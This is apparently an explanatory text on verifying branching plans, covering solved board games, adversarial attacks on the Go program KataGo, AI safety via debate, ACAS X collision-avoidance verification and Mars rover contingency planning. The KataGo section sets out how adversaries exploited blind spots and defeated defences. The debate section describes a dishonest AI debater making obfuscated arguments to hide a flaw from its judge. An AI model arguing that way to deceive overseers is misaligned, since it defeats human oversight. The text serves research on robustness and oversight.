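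A computation this long can contain errors. The team checked its results for consistency, had parts of them independently verified, and compared the main lines with human analysis, finding mistakes only in the human analysis. They also argue that a single wrong value 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the final result. This is convincing for isolated faults such as a corrupted file, but less so for a bug that affects many positions in the same way. Draws by repetition posed a risk of that second kind. Because some draws result from repeating a position, the value of a position can depend on how the players reached it, and standard search algorithms may wrongly record a draw. The board alone is then an incomplete description of the state, like the table that left out whether the bridge would hold. The team developed a new algorithm to handle this.

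Checkers is only "weakly" solved, which means that the result from the starting position is known, and so is a strategy that achieves it. A strong solution would give the result of every position that can arise, but a table of all positions would need about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. The weak solution doesn't cover most positions the strategy avoids, so it may not help someone who takes over a game halfway through. The proof tree also may not show how to win if the opponent blunders into a lost position, because a draw already meets the specification.

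### Othello

Othello is a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players turn over each other's discs. An average position offers about ten moves and a game lasts about 58 moves, so roughly 10^58 games are possible, and the formula gives a smallest proof tree of about 2 × 10^29. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions to prove that this game too is a draw. The formula overestimates the work partly because it ignores repeated positions and assumes that every move leaves the opponent equally many replies, when a prover can choose moves that leave few.

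Takizawa began with the positions that have 50 empty squares, which arise after ten moves. There are 2,958,551 of them, not counting mirror images and positions without a legal move. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the value of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. All 2,587 estimates were correct. Proving this required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax did by searching to the end of the game.

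Much of that effort went into positions where one side seemed to be winning easily. Takizawa included them since he does not consider a game solved if positions were left out because their estimates looked decisive. Edax took unexpectedly long on some of these positions. Takizawa suspects that its evaluation function makes large, systematic errors on positions that rarely occur in real games, so the errors would hardly ever matter in an ordinary match.

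This is also a weak solution, and Takizawa describes it as just above the threshold for one. His perfect player looks up moves in a table until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax, which may need a lot of computation for difficult positions. The player never loses, but it may fail to exploit a blunder. Takizawa proposed the name "semi-strong" for a solution that would exploit blunders. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) developed this idea into a guarantee for every position that can arise when at least one player plays optimally, and achieved it for Connect Four and for Othello on a six-by-six board. Othello on the full board still has only Takizawa's weak solution.

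### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for a proof that covers the full board. The strongest programs rely on learning instead. KataGo, the leading open-source program, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a tree search that looks ahead from the current position. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it mostly practised on positions that its own style of play produces. Since 2019, many amateurs and professionals have played against it and used it for analysis.

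Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not see the network's weights. It would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

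The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost every game under this restriction, so they trained another.

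The new adversary found a blind spot in KataGo's play itself. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary coaxed KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped, but not enough:

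| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the version with the passing rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

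The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other people have since used the method against several more programs. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained on. The weakness was widespread, but the details of the attack depended on the opponent.

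Ordinary results could hardly have revealed this weakness. Suppose that dangerous rings appear in one normal game in 100,000, and that KataGo loses every such game. Its overall win rate then falls by a thousandth of a percentage point, which no test match would detect. But an adversary can bring about the same position in nearly every game, so how often a branch occurs against ordinary opponents is a poor guide to how often it will occur when an opponent is trying to cause it. Kaplan and Garrick's calculation already limits what a clean record can show about rare events, and this is a further reason for caution. The checkers proof avoids the problem because it covers foolish-looking replies along with every other legal reply.

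KataGo's opening books, which collect its analysis of openings on a nine-by-nine board, show a milder form of the same unevenness. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most lines rated as draws kept that rating after much more analysis, but the estimates for some side variations changed considerably.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

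In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included much more practice on rings. Against the network of December 2023, a new ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to FAR.AI's overview *Beyond the Board*, 27% at 65,536. Another adversary, which did not use rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits. After the developers added both attacks to the training positions, an attack with a larger ring won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

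For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. All of these attacks used rings. The variations look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo did not transfer what it had learned from one to the next.

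Their last experiment tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might misread a large ring. The team trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a ring attack still beat it in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause, because training only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions.

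*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from combining the two types of network. On 24 games from the original attack, its measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But these were recorded games, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. Their defences failed against an adversary that could adapt, and Ju and colleagues did not test against one.

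Fixing each counterexample as it was found therefore did not make KataGo safe, even when the known ones all belonged to one family. In the arms race, finding new flaws also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest attack methods that need less computing power, so that training can include many more kinds of attack, and training methods that use a more varied set of opponents.

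Proof is still possible for small parts of a Go game. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems on the full-size board in which a solver proved whether a group of stones can survive. The solver identifies the zone of the board that can affect the outcome, so the proof need not examine moves outside it one by one. Like the checkers proof, each of these proofs covers every reply, but only for one local fight.

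### A critic who picks one line

No reviewer could read 10^29 lines of Othello, but one line has only about 58 moves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a method in which a human judge needs to read only one line. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. When the question is whether a branching plan works, one system defends the plan and the other criticizes it. At each fork, the critic chooses what happens and the defender gives the plan's response. The judge then decides whether the resulting line ended well.

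The critic has no winning line against a strong plan. If the plan is not strong, a perfect critic will pick a line on which it fails. That one line refutes the plan, so the judge never needs to know how many others there are. With perfect play on both sides and a polynomial-time judge, debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. These include checking the loop-free knowledge-based programs of the Minesweeper section, but not those with loops.

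A critic that defeats a plan proves it has a flaw, but failing to defeat it shows only that this critic found nothing on this attempt. For years KataGo's critics were strong human players and KataGo itself, and they missed the rings. The critic that found them was a much worse Go player than either. It was trained only to beat KataGo, could query the network of a frozen version, and used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. A useful critic may therefore be weaker overall than the planner, which is encouraging for people who have to review plans made by something more capable than themselves. But when a critic finds no flaw, the reviewer needs to know how hard it searched and what access it had.

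The judge must also be able to evaluate the position at the end of the line. In a finished game of Go, the judge only has to count, provided everyone agrees on the rules. The passing attack won under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, although human players would normally have removed the adversary's hopeless stones before counting. If the line stops earlier, the judge has to estimate who is ahead. KataGo's estimates in the ring games were confidently wrong until just before the capture, so a judge who relied on them would have ruled for the wrong side. Real plans seldom have a final score, so the judge may have to decide whether an unfinished course of events is acceptable.

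A debate about whether a plan ever fails does not settle how risky the plan is, because even a fair verdict on one line of play does not show how likely that line is.

Later work has partly addressed how much computation it takes to argue well. The 2018 scheme assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives new rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. These rules also cover systems that behave partly at random. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much time the judge needs.

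Another difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, named in a December 2020 AI Alignment Forum post cited by *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A dishonest debater makes an argument with so many steps that the opponent cannot find the faulty one, even though they can tell the conclusion is wrong. Similarly, a critic of a plan could have good evidence that it sometimes fails but no failing line to show the judge. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another set of rules, called prover-estimator debate, to avoid the problem.

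Irving and his co-authors had tried their idea only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and wrote that testing it with human judges would take much more research. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gives a favourable answer in its title, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) warns in its title about the judge. In the 2026 paper, debaters write each turn from two separate plans, one that fixes the evidence and conclusion and one that sets the style, so the same facts can be presented to a judge in different styles.

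## ACAS X: checking an aircraft collision-avoidance table point by point

The rules of checkers describe the game exactly, but a proof about aircraft and pilots depends on a model of how they behave, which may be wrong. ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it, is one of the most thoroughly checked policies whose proofs depend on such a model. Its advice comes from a table with hundreds of billions of cases, and researchers have compared every one with a mathematical proof.

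The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the development of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that all large passenger aircraft must carry. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) checks "run 13" of ACAS Xa, the version for aircraft with a pilot on board. The FAA sponsored the work, and the researchers worked closely with the system's designers. Another version, ACAS Xu, is for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns.

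### From a decision process to 648 billion points

ACAS Xa gives only vertical advice. Its advisories range from "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more", and it shows "clear of conflict" when the pilot need not act. Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the two come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The intruder must therefore stay out of a flat disc around the ownship, shaped like a hockey puck.

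The designers modelled the problem as a Markov decision process. Such a model has states, actions, a reward or penalty for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. For ACAS X, the probabilities describe how the two aircraft may climb, descend or turn. A near-collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, because advisories disrupt the pilot's work. A program then computes a score *Q* for every action *a* in every state *s*:

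*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward or penalty and *T* is the probability that the next state is *s*′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in each. In flight, the system picks the action with the highest score.

The optimisation gives the policy with the best average result under the model, which is not necessarily a strong plan. That policy can have a slightly higher chance of a near-collision than another policy if it causes fewer interruptions.

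The score table covers seven dimensions, each with a limited number of values:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| Direction of relative horizontal motion | 37 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Ownship's climb rate | 25 |
| Intruder's climb rate | 25 |
| Difference in height | 45 |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 |

Multiplying these gives 648,591,384,375 grid points, which would take a person more than 20,000 years to check at one point per second. ACAS X produces them from two much smaller tables that it looks up in succession, one with 698,819 points for the three horizontal dimensions and another with 38,053,125. But the advice can differ arbitrarily from one grid point to the next, so Jeannin and colleagues could not use symmetry to skip any.

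A pilot can follow "climb" in infinitely many ways, so reading the advice at each point is also not enough to determine whether any of them leads to a near-collision.

### The safe region for an advisory

Jeannin and colleagues dealt with the pilot's many possible responses by looking at the most extreme one. Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches that rate. The lowest path that still complies is therefore a parabola followed by a straight line. If *v* is the climb rate at the start, *u* the advised rate and *a* the acceleration, the height gained after *t* seconds is

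*n*(*t*) = *vt* + *at*²/2 until the climb rate reaches *u*, and

*n*(*t*) = *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) afterwards.

A pilot who obeys the advisory is always on or above this path. The intruder is therefore safe if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path. If it starts at distance *r* and height *h* relative to the ownship, and the two aircraft approach each other at speed *c*, the condition is

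for every *t* ≥ 0: |*r* − *ct*| > 500 or *h* < *n*(*t*) − 100.

The positions that satisfy it make up the advisory's safe region. These formulas are for an intruder in level flight. If the intruder is climbing or descending, *v* and *u* are measured relative to its vertical speed.

Suppose two aircraft in level flight are 10,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second. They come within 500 feet horizontally after 19 seconds. By then, the lowest path has risen 25 × 19 − 39 = 436 feet, and it keeps rising. The climb advisory is therefore safe, however the pilot complies with it, if the intruder starts less than 336 feet above the ownship or anywhere below it.

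The result depends heavily on the assumptions about the pilot. In the worst case that Jeannin and colleagues allow, the pilot takes three seconds to react and meanwhile accelerates downwards at a third of gravity, which lowers the limit from 336 feet to about 49.

Real encounters happen in three dimensions, but the problem reduces to two if neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed. The intruder then moves in a straight line relative to the ownship, and only the vertical plane through that line matters. If the line misses the centre of the puck, the puck's cross-section in that plane is narrower than its full diameter.

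### Proving the region safe

The argument about the lowest path is intuitive but could contain a mistake, so the team proved it in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Hybrid systems combine discrete decisions, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion, such as flight.

The model is a loop. In each round, ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or chooses any other whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft fly on for any length of time. The theorem is that if the intruder starts in the safe region, no near-collision ever happens, however many rounds follow. The proof uses the invariant that the intruder stays in the safe region of the current advisory.

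The proof covers infinitely many branches because it holds for every compliant response by the pilot and for any number of changes between safe advisories. Speeds, accelerations and the size of the puck are symbols in the proof, so it also holds for other values. Engineers can reuse the proof when the table changes, because the table does not appear in it.

The condition "for every *t*" suits a proof but is awkward to compute billions of times. The team therefore also described the region's edges directly, as pieces of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that the two descriptions are equivalent. Transferring the safety proof from one description to the other was tedious and took more than 200 proof commands. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) presents a method that does the same transfer in 16 commands.

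### Comparing the table with the proof

With the second description, checking a grid point takes only simple arithmetic. A program looks up the advisory with the highest score and tests whether the intruder is in that advisory's safe region. If it is not, the program tests whether any other advisory would have been safe. If so, the point is a counterexample. If not, no advisory could have helped, as when two aircraft are flying head-on and are too close to manoeuvre.

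The team checked every grid point twice, with different assumptions about how quickly the pilot reacts:

| Pilot reacts | Safe or beyond help | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) |
| At once | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7% includes points where nothing could have prevented a near-collision, so it is not a safety score. The designers placed the grid points closer together where they expected more danger, with height differences in steps of 50 feet near the ownship and up to 4,000 feet far from it, and most of the points describe situations that aircraft rarely get into, so the 2.3% is not the probability of bad advice in flight.

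A slower pilot produces fewer counterexamples. One likely reason is that a delay leaves fewer ways to avoid a collision, so some points that would have been counterexamples become points where no advice would help. The count can therefore fall while the situation gets worse.

"Clear of conflict" needs checking too, because giving no advisory can be a mistake. The system can issue a new advisory every second, so Jeannin and colleagues count "clear of conflict" as safe if some advisory would still work a second later. In one counterexample, the ownship is in level flight and the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table gives "clear of conflict", but if the pilot happens to start climbing during the next second, even an advisory to descend comes too late. The aircraft then pass 99.84 feet apart vertically, missing the 100-foot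 minimum by only about two inches.

### A "do not climb" advisory that created a collision course

A more serious counterexample came from the run in which the pilot reacts at once. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance between them shrinks by 180 feet per second.

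If both aircraft carry on, they don't collide. They pass through the same height after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. After 22 seconds, the ownship is directly above the intruder, by about 1,000 feet.

The table gives "do not climb". The pilot levels off over about six seconds, climbing another 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending and, after 22 seconds, is only 89 feet above the height at which the ownship started. The two aircraft are then less than 70 feet apart vertically, which is a near-collision.

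A person reading the table would probably have approved this entry, since it seems sensible to stop climbing when another aircraft is above. The mistake shows only when someone works out where both aircraft will be 22 seconds later.

When the ACAS X team inspected the table, they found that a major cause was inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. They were improving those estimates when the 2015 paper appeared. According to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), the team had also found a very similar "do not climb" case in simulations, independently of the proof. The near-collision happens only if the system doesn't change its advice for 20 seconds, although it can do so every second.

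### What the check left out

Several assumptions limit the results. Neither aircraft turns, and the intruder never changes its vertical speed. The ownship has exact data on both aircraft's positions and velocities. There is only one intruder, and it has no collision-avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-flight assumption by saying that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, but a collision-avoidance system also has to work when the other pilot reacts.

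The model also assumes that the pilot follows the system's advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The safe regions do not guarantee safety for a pilot who follows the controller instead.

The check covered only the score table, but the full system also adjusts the scores in flight, for example near the ground or to coordinate with another equipped aircraft. The check also covered only the grid points, and real aircraft are nearly always between them. There the system blends the scores of the surrounding points, which can produce advice that it would not give at any of those points. Suppose "climb", "do not descend" and "descend" score 10, 6 and 0 at one point and 0, 6 and 10 at the next. Halfway between, the scores are 5, 6 and 5, so the system chooses "do not descend". A check of the two points would not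 test that choice, because the system chooses "climb" at one and "descend" at the other.

Another assumption caused many false alarms. The proof lets ACAS X change its advisory but requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. The comparison therefore treated each entry of a branching policy as a linear plan. In practice, ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and strengthens or reverses it if the danger grows. The method rejects such an advisory even when there is plenty of time to correct it. When the researchers simulated many of the counterexamples with the full system, ACAS X resolved many of them with later advisories.

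Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using the safe regions in the system itself. The designers could penalise unsafe advisories heavily when they compute the table, or the system could make the same adjustment to the scores in flight. Alternatively, a separate component could check the final advisory and replace it if it is unsafe. A check in flight would remove the need to inspect the points between the grid points in advance, but the guarantee would still depend on the assumptions about flight and the pilot.

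### Advisories that a later one can correct

ACAS X's designers told the researchers that the test was too strict, and the 2016 paper is partly a response. It calls an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

To test whether the first advisory is safeable, the program computes the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach if the pilot follows it for a few seconds. From the lowest position, it tries the strongest advisory in the same direction. From the highest, it tries the strongest advisory in the opposite direction. If either keeps the aircraft apart, the first advisory is safeable. This test requires an upper limit on how hard the pilot may climb, which the earlier model did not have. Without that limit, an advisory to climb could never count as safe when the ownship would otherwise pass well below the intruder.

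The team ran the comparison for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. They found between 31.6 million and 898.7 million safeable counterexamples, or 0.005% to 0.14% of all points. Under the stricter test, each combination gave about 15 billion counterexamples, although that count covered only the 196 billion points where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Allowing for later advisories thus reduced the count at least 17-fold.

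The remaining counterexamples deserve more attention because later advisories may not be able to correct them. In one, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, and closing slowly. The ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the table gives "maintain descent". The strongest advisory to descend is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too small a change to avoid the other aircraft, and the pilot could not respond to a reversal in time. "Do not descend" at the start, followed by stronger advisories to climb, would have kept the aircraft apart.

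This test checks whether one follow-up, fixed in advance, would work for every path the pilot might take in the first few seconds, so even it does not treat the policy as fully contingent. The real system selects its follow-up based on the path the pilot actually took, so some of the counterexamples may still be false alarms. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because it gives no guarantee between grid points.

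### An intruder that makes its own decisions

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a hybrid game between the ownship and the intruder, which make decisions independently while both keep moving. The intruder's pilot presumably does not want a collision, but a confused pilot can manoeuvre as harmfully as an attacker, so the proof covers the worst case.

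Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, under stated starting conditions, the ownship has a winning strategy, a way to stay clear whatever the intruder does. The checkers proof gives the same kind of guarantee. The ownship's guarantee requires a limit on the intruder's manoeuvres, because no strategy can ensure escape from an aircraft more agile than the ownship. The theorem establishes only that a safe manoeuvre exists. Checking whether ACAS X recommends it requires another comparison with the table.

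### Neural-network versions of the table

The table is also too big for many aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores for ACAS X take hundreds of gigabytes, and that even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu's turning advice takes more than two gigabytes. A recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to imitate the tables.

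In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues replaced a two-gigabyte table for a small-drone prototype with 50 neural networks that take up 792 kilobytes. But the networks' advisory matched the table's in only 94.4% of states, so a check of the table no longer applies to the system that would fly.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used the safeable regions to check networks directly. They worked with VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system loosely modelled on an early ACAS Xa prototype. Their tool, Reluplex, either finds an input that makes a network give a forbidden output or proves that no such input exists, even between grid points. Reluplex can handle only straight boundaries, so they replaced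 the regions' curved edges with straight segments, always erring on the side of calling a position unsafe.

Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, about 9%. Most involved the advisory "clear of conflict", and they were most common about seven seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation. Some may be false alarms, partly because the networks do not receive the closing speed as an input. Without it, Julian and colleagues had to assume the worst case, in which aircraft that come within 500 feet of each other horizontally stay that close indefinitely.

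A wrong output does not always lead to a collision, because later advice may correct it. Irfan and colleagues found inputs where a slight change altered their networks' advice. They then analysed the positions an aircraft could reach by following the networks' advice throughout an encounter, and found no collisions under their assumptions about how aircraft move.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, later got less reassuring results when they checked VerticalCAS's networks against the safe region that Jeannin and colleagues had proved. If a network always stays within that region, the proof guarantees its safety for unlimited time. They examined every input with an intruder in level flight, leaving out "clear of conflict" advice. The system has a separate network for each previous advisory. The networks for "do not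 climb" and "do not descend" passed, but the other six tested failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs.

In one failure, the network switches from telling the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more to advising a descent at that rate, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. When Teuber and colleagues also let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples in a partial search even for the two networks that had passed. Because they used the original safe region, which requires an advisory to be safe forever, some of the unsafe regions may again be cases that later advice would correct.

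Researchers continue to combine proofs with other methods. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the obstacles to regulatory acceptance of such systems, cites the ACAS X proofs along with work on stress testing in simulation. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to be in operation around 2020. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still describe it as a future system and say that current avionics hardware cannot run it.

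They analyse the Safety Net, a possible solution from an earlier study. It combines a neural network with a small lookup table. They train the network on every grid point, since the aim is to memorise the original table. They then test it on every point and store the correct advisory in the lookup table wherever the network is wrong. The networks were right on at least 97% of the points, and the lookup tables corrected the rest. For VerticalCAS, which has about 36 million grid points, the network and lookup table together take less than a tenth of the storage the original table needs. The full ACAS Xa and Xu specifications cover up to about 10,000 times as many states as the simplified systems.

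Christensen and colleagues present the exact match at every grid point as a way to meet European certification requirements. The match guarantees that the Safety Net faithfully copies the original table, which serves as the specification. If that table contained an entry like the "do not climb" above, the Safety Net would reproduce it and pass the test.

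## Spacecraft and Mars rovers: from fixed commands to branching plans

NASA's Mars rover teams preferred plans that people could read in full before sending them, unlike the ACAS X table, which was checked by a computer that compared every entry with a proof. Sojourner, the small rover that landed in 1997, carried out only linear plans of simple commands with fixed start times. In *Automated Generation of Understandable Contingency Plans*, Horstmann and Zilberstein (2003) call this method the safest but inefficient, and cite an estimate that plan failures left the rover idle 50% to 70% of the time on average.

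Fixed times work badly on Mars because planners on Earth can't know how long anything will take. In *Incremental Contingency Planning*, Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues note that the length of a drive depends on the slope, the soil and how much the wheels slip. A drive that overruns its slot can disrupt the commands after it, but a slot long enough to prevent this usually leaves the rover waiting. They attribute Sojourner's idle time to both failed plans and overcautious ones.

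A policy computed from a Markov decision process, like the one behind ACAS X, could have adapted at every step, but NASA considered such policies too risky. Horstmann and Zilberstein explain that such policies are optimal only if the model is accurate. If it isn't, they may produce odd behaviour that is hard to detect.

The rover also could not simply replan whenever something went wrong. Dearden and colleagues give three reasons: rover computers were slow, staff on Earth had to approve risky actions in advance and could usually send commands only once a day, and some responses need preparation. For example, a backup device may have to warm up before the rover can switch to it, and it is too late to start once the main device has failed. Researchers therefore looked for ways to write some branches in advance while keeping the plan reviewable.

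### Adding branches where they gain the most

Just-in-case planning starts with a linear plan that assumes every action takes the expected time and energy. The planner finds the point where this plan is most likely to fail, adds a branch there, and repeats until the plan is robust enough or time runs out. The method comes from scheduling automatic telescopes.

Dearden and colleagues show that the point where a plan is most likely to fail can be a poor place for a branch. Suppose a rover has 20 units of energy and a plan with two actions, each of which uses between 5 and 15 units. The first action can never exhaust the battery, so any failure comes during or after the second, when no energy is left for an alternative. A branch between the two actions is more useful, because the rover can still switch to an action that uses less energy if the first has used too much.

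Their planner therefore branches where the expected gain is largest. It simulates the plan many times to predict how much time and energy would be left at each possible branch point, then estimates the value of the best alternative from there. Calculating the exact gain would require building every alternative, so the planner estimates it by working backwards from the goals.

In one example, a rover's main goal is worth 5 points and takes two actions. Each action uses about 10 amp-hours and may start only if the battery holds at least 15, so the rover needs 25 to begin. A lesser goal, worth 1 point, takes three small actions that use 6 amp-hours in total. The plan can branch at the start, sending the rover to the main goal if it has at least 25 amp-hours and to the lesser goal if it has between 6 and 25. A reviewer can check a branch like this with simple arithmetic.

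The method does not guarantee the best possible plan. Each new branch improves the plan, but the process can stop when no single addition helps, even though a different set of branches would do better. It also leaves out anything the planner expects to matter little, and that judgement depends on the same model that may be wrong. Missing branches are more tolerable on Mars than in a collision-avoidance system, because a rover that reaches the end of its instructions can often wait for new ones.

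### Limiting the number of branches

Another approach is to find the best plan with at most *k* branches. With *k* = 0 the result is a linear plan, and with no limit it is a full policy. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith give three reasons for keeping rover plans simple. Scientists and operations staff have to understand and modify them. Engineers have to simulate each plan in detail, including its effects on energy and temperature, in little time. The communication link to the rover and the rover's storage are also limited.

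The limit can apply to the whole plan or to each path through it. If every observation has two possible results, a plan with ten branch points in total has at most 11 endings, while a plan with ten on every path has up to 2^10 = 1,024.

Finding the best plan within a limit can be harder than finding the best policy. An agent that follows a policy always observes its state, so a planner can work backwards and choose the best action for each state separately. With a limit, the rover acts without using new observations between branch points, and the planner has to work with belief states. Meuleau and Smith handle this by treating observation as an action that uses up one of the remaining branch points. If *b* is a belief state with a probability for each possible state, then the best expected reward *V*(*b*, *k*) is the larger of

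- Σ *P*(*o*) × *V*(*b*ₒ, *k* − 1), for looking now and branching on the observation *o*
- max [*r*(*b*, *a*) + *V*(*b*ₐ, *k*)], for taking the best action *a* without looking

Here *r* is the expected immediate reward, and *b*ₒ and *b*ₐ are the belief states after the observation and the action. The planner computes these values backwards from the end of the plan. When *k* is 0, only the second option remains.

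The calculation gives the value of the best plan for every branch limit up to *k*, so a mission team can see how much reward each extra branch would add and decide whether that branch is worth reviewing. But limiting branches sacrifices some reward, and between branch points the rover follows its plan regardless of what it could have observed. The exact method also works only for small problems. Meuleau and Smith expected real missions to use approximate methods and intended theirs partly as a benchmark for them.

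A limit on branches also does not ensure that a plan is easy to check, since the Minesweeper program was only three lines long.

### Rewriting a policy as a readable graph

Horstmann and Zilberstein start from an optimal policy and rewrite it as a graph. Each node holds an action, and each edge has a label that states when to move to the next node. They measure how hard such a plan is to understand by

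complexity = number of nodes × average branching × average label size

where average branching is the number of edges leaving a node, and label size counts the separate conditions in a label.

They try this on a rover that has a limited time to work on a slope with seven positions. It can collect data at the bottom (position 1) or, for a higher reward, at the top (position 7), and must finish in position 4. Actions take uncertain amounts of time. The policy is a table of positions and remaining times. Turning it directly into a graph gives three nodes, for "left", "right" and "collect", and nine edges labelled with long lists of states. One of the best graphs has six nodes and amounts to these instructions:

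1. Move up until you reach position 7.
2. Collect data while at least 128 seconds remain.
3. Move down until you reach position 1.
4. Collect data while at least 57 seconds remain.
5. Move up to position 4.
6. Wait there until time runs out.

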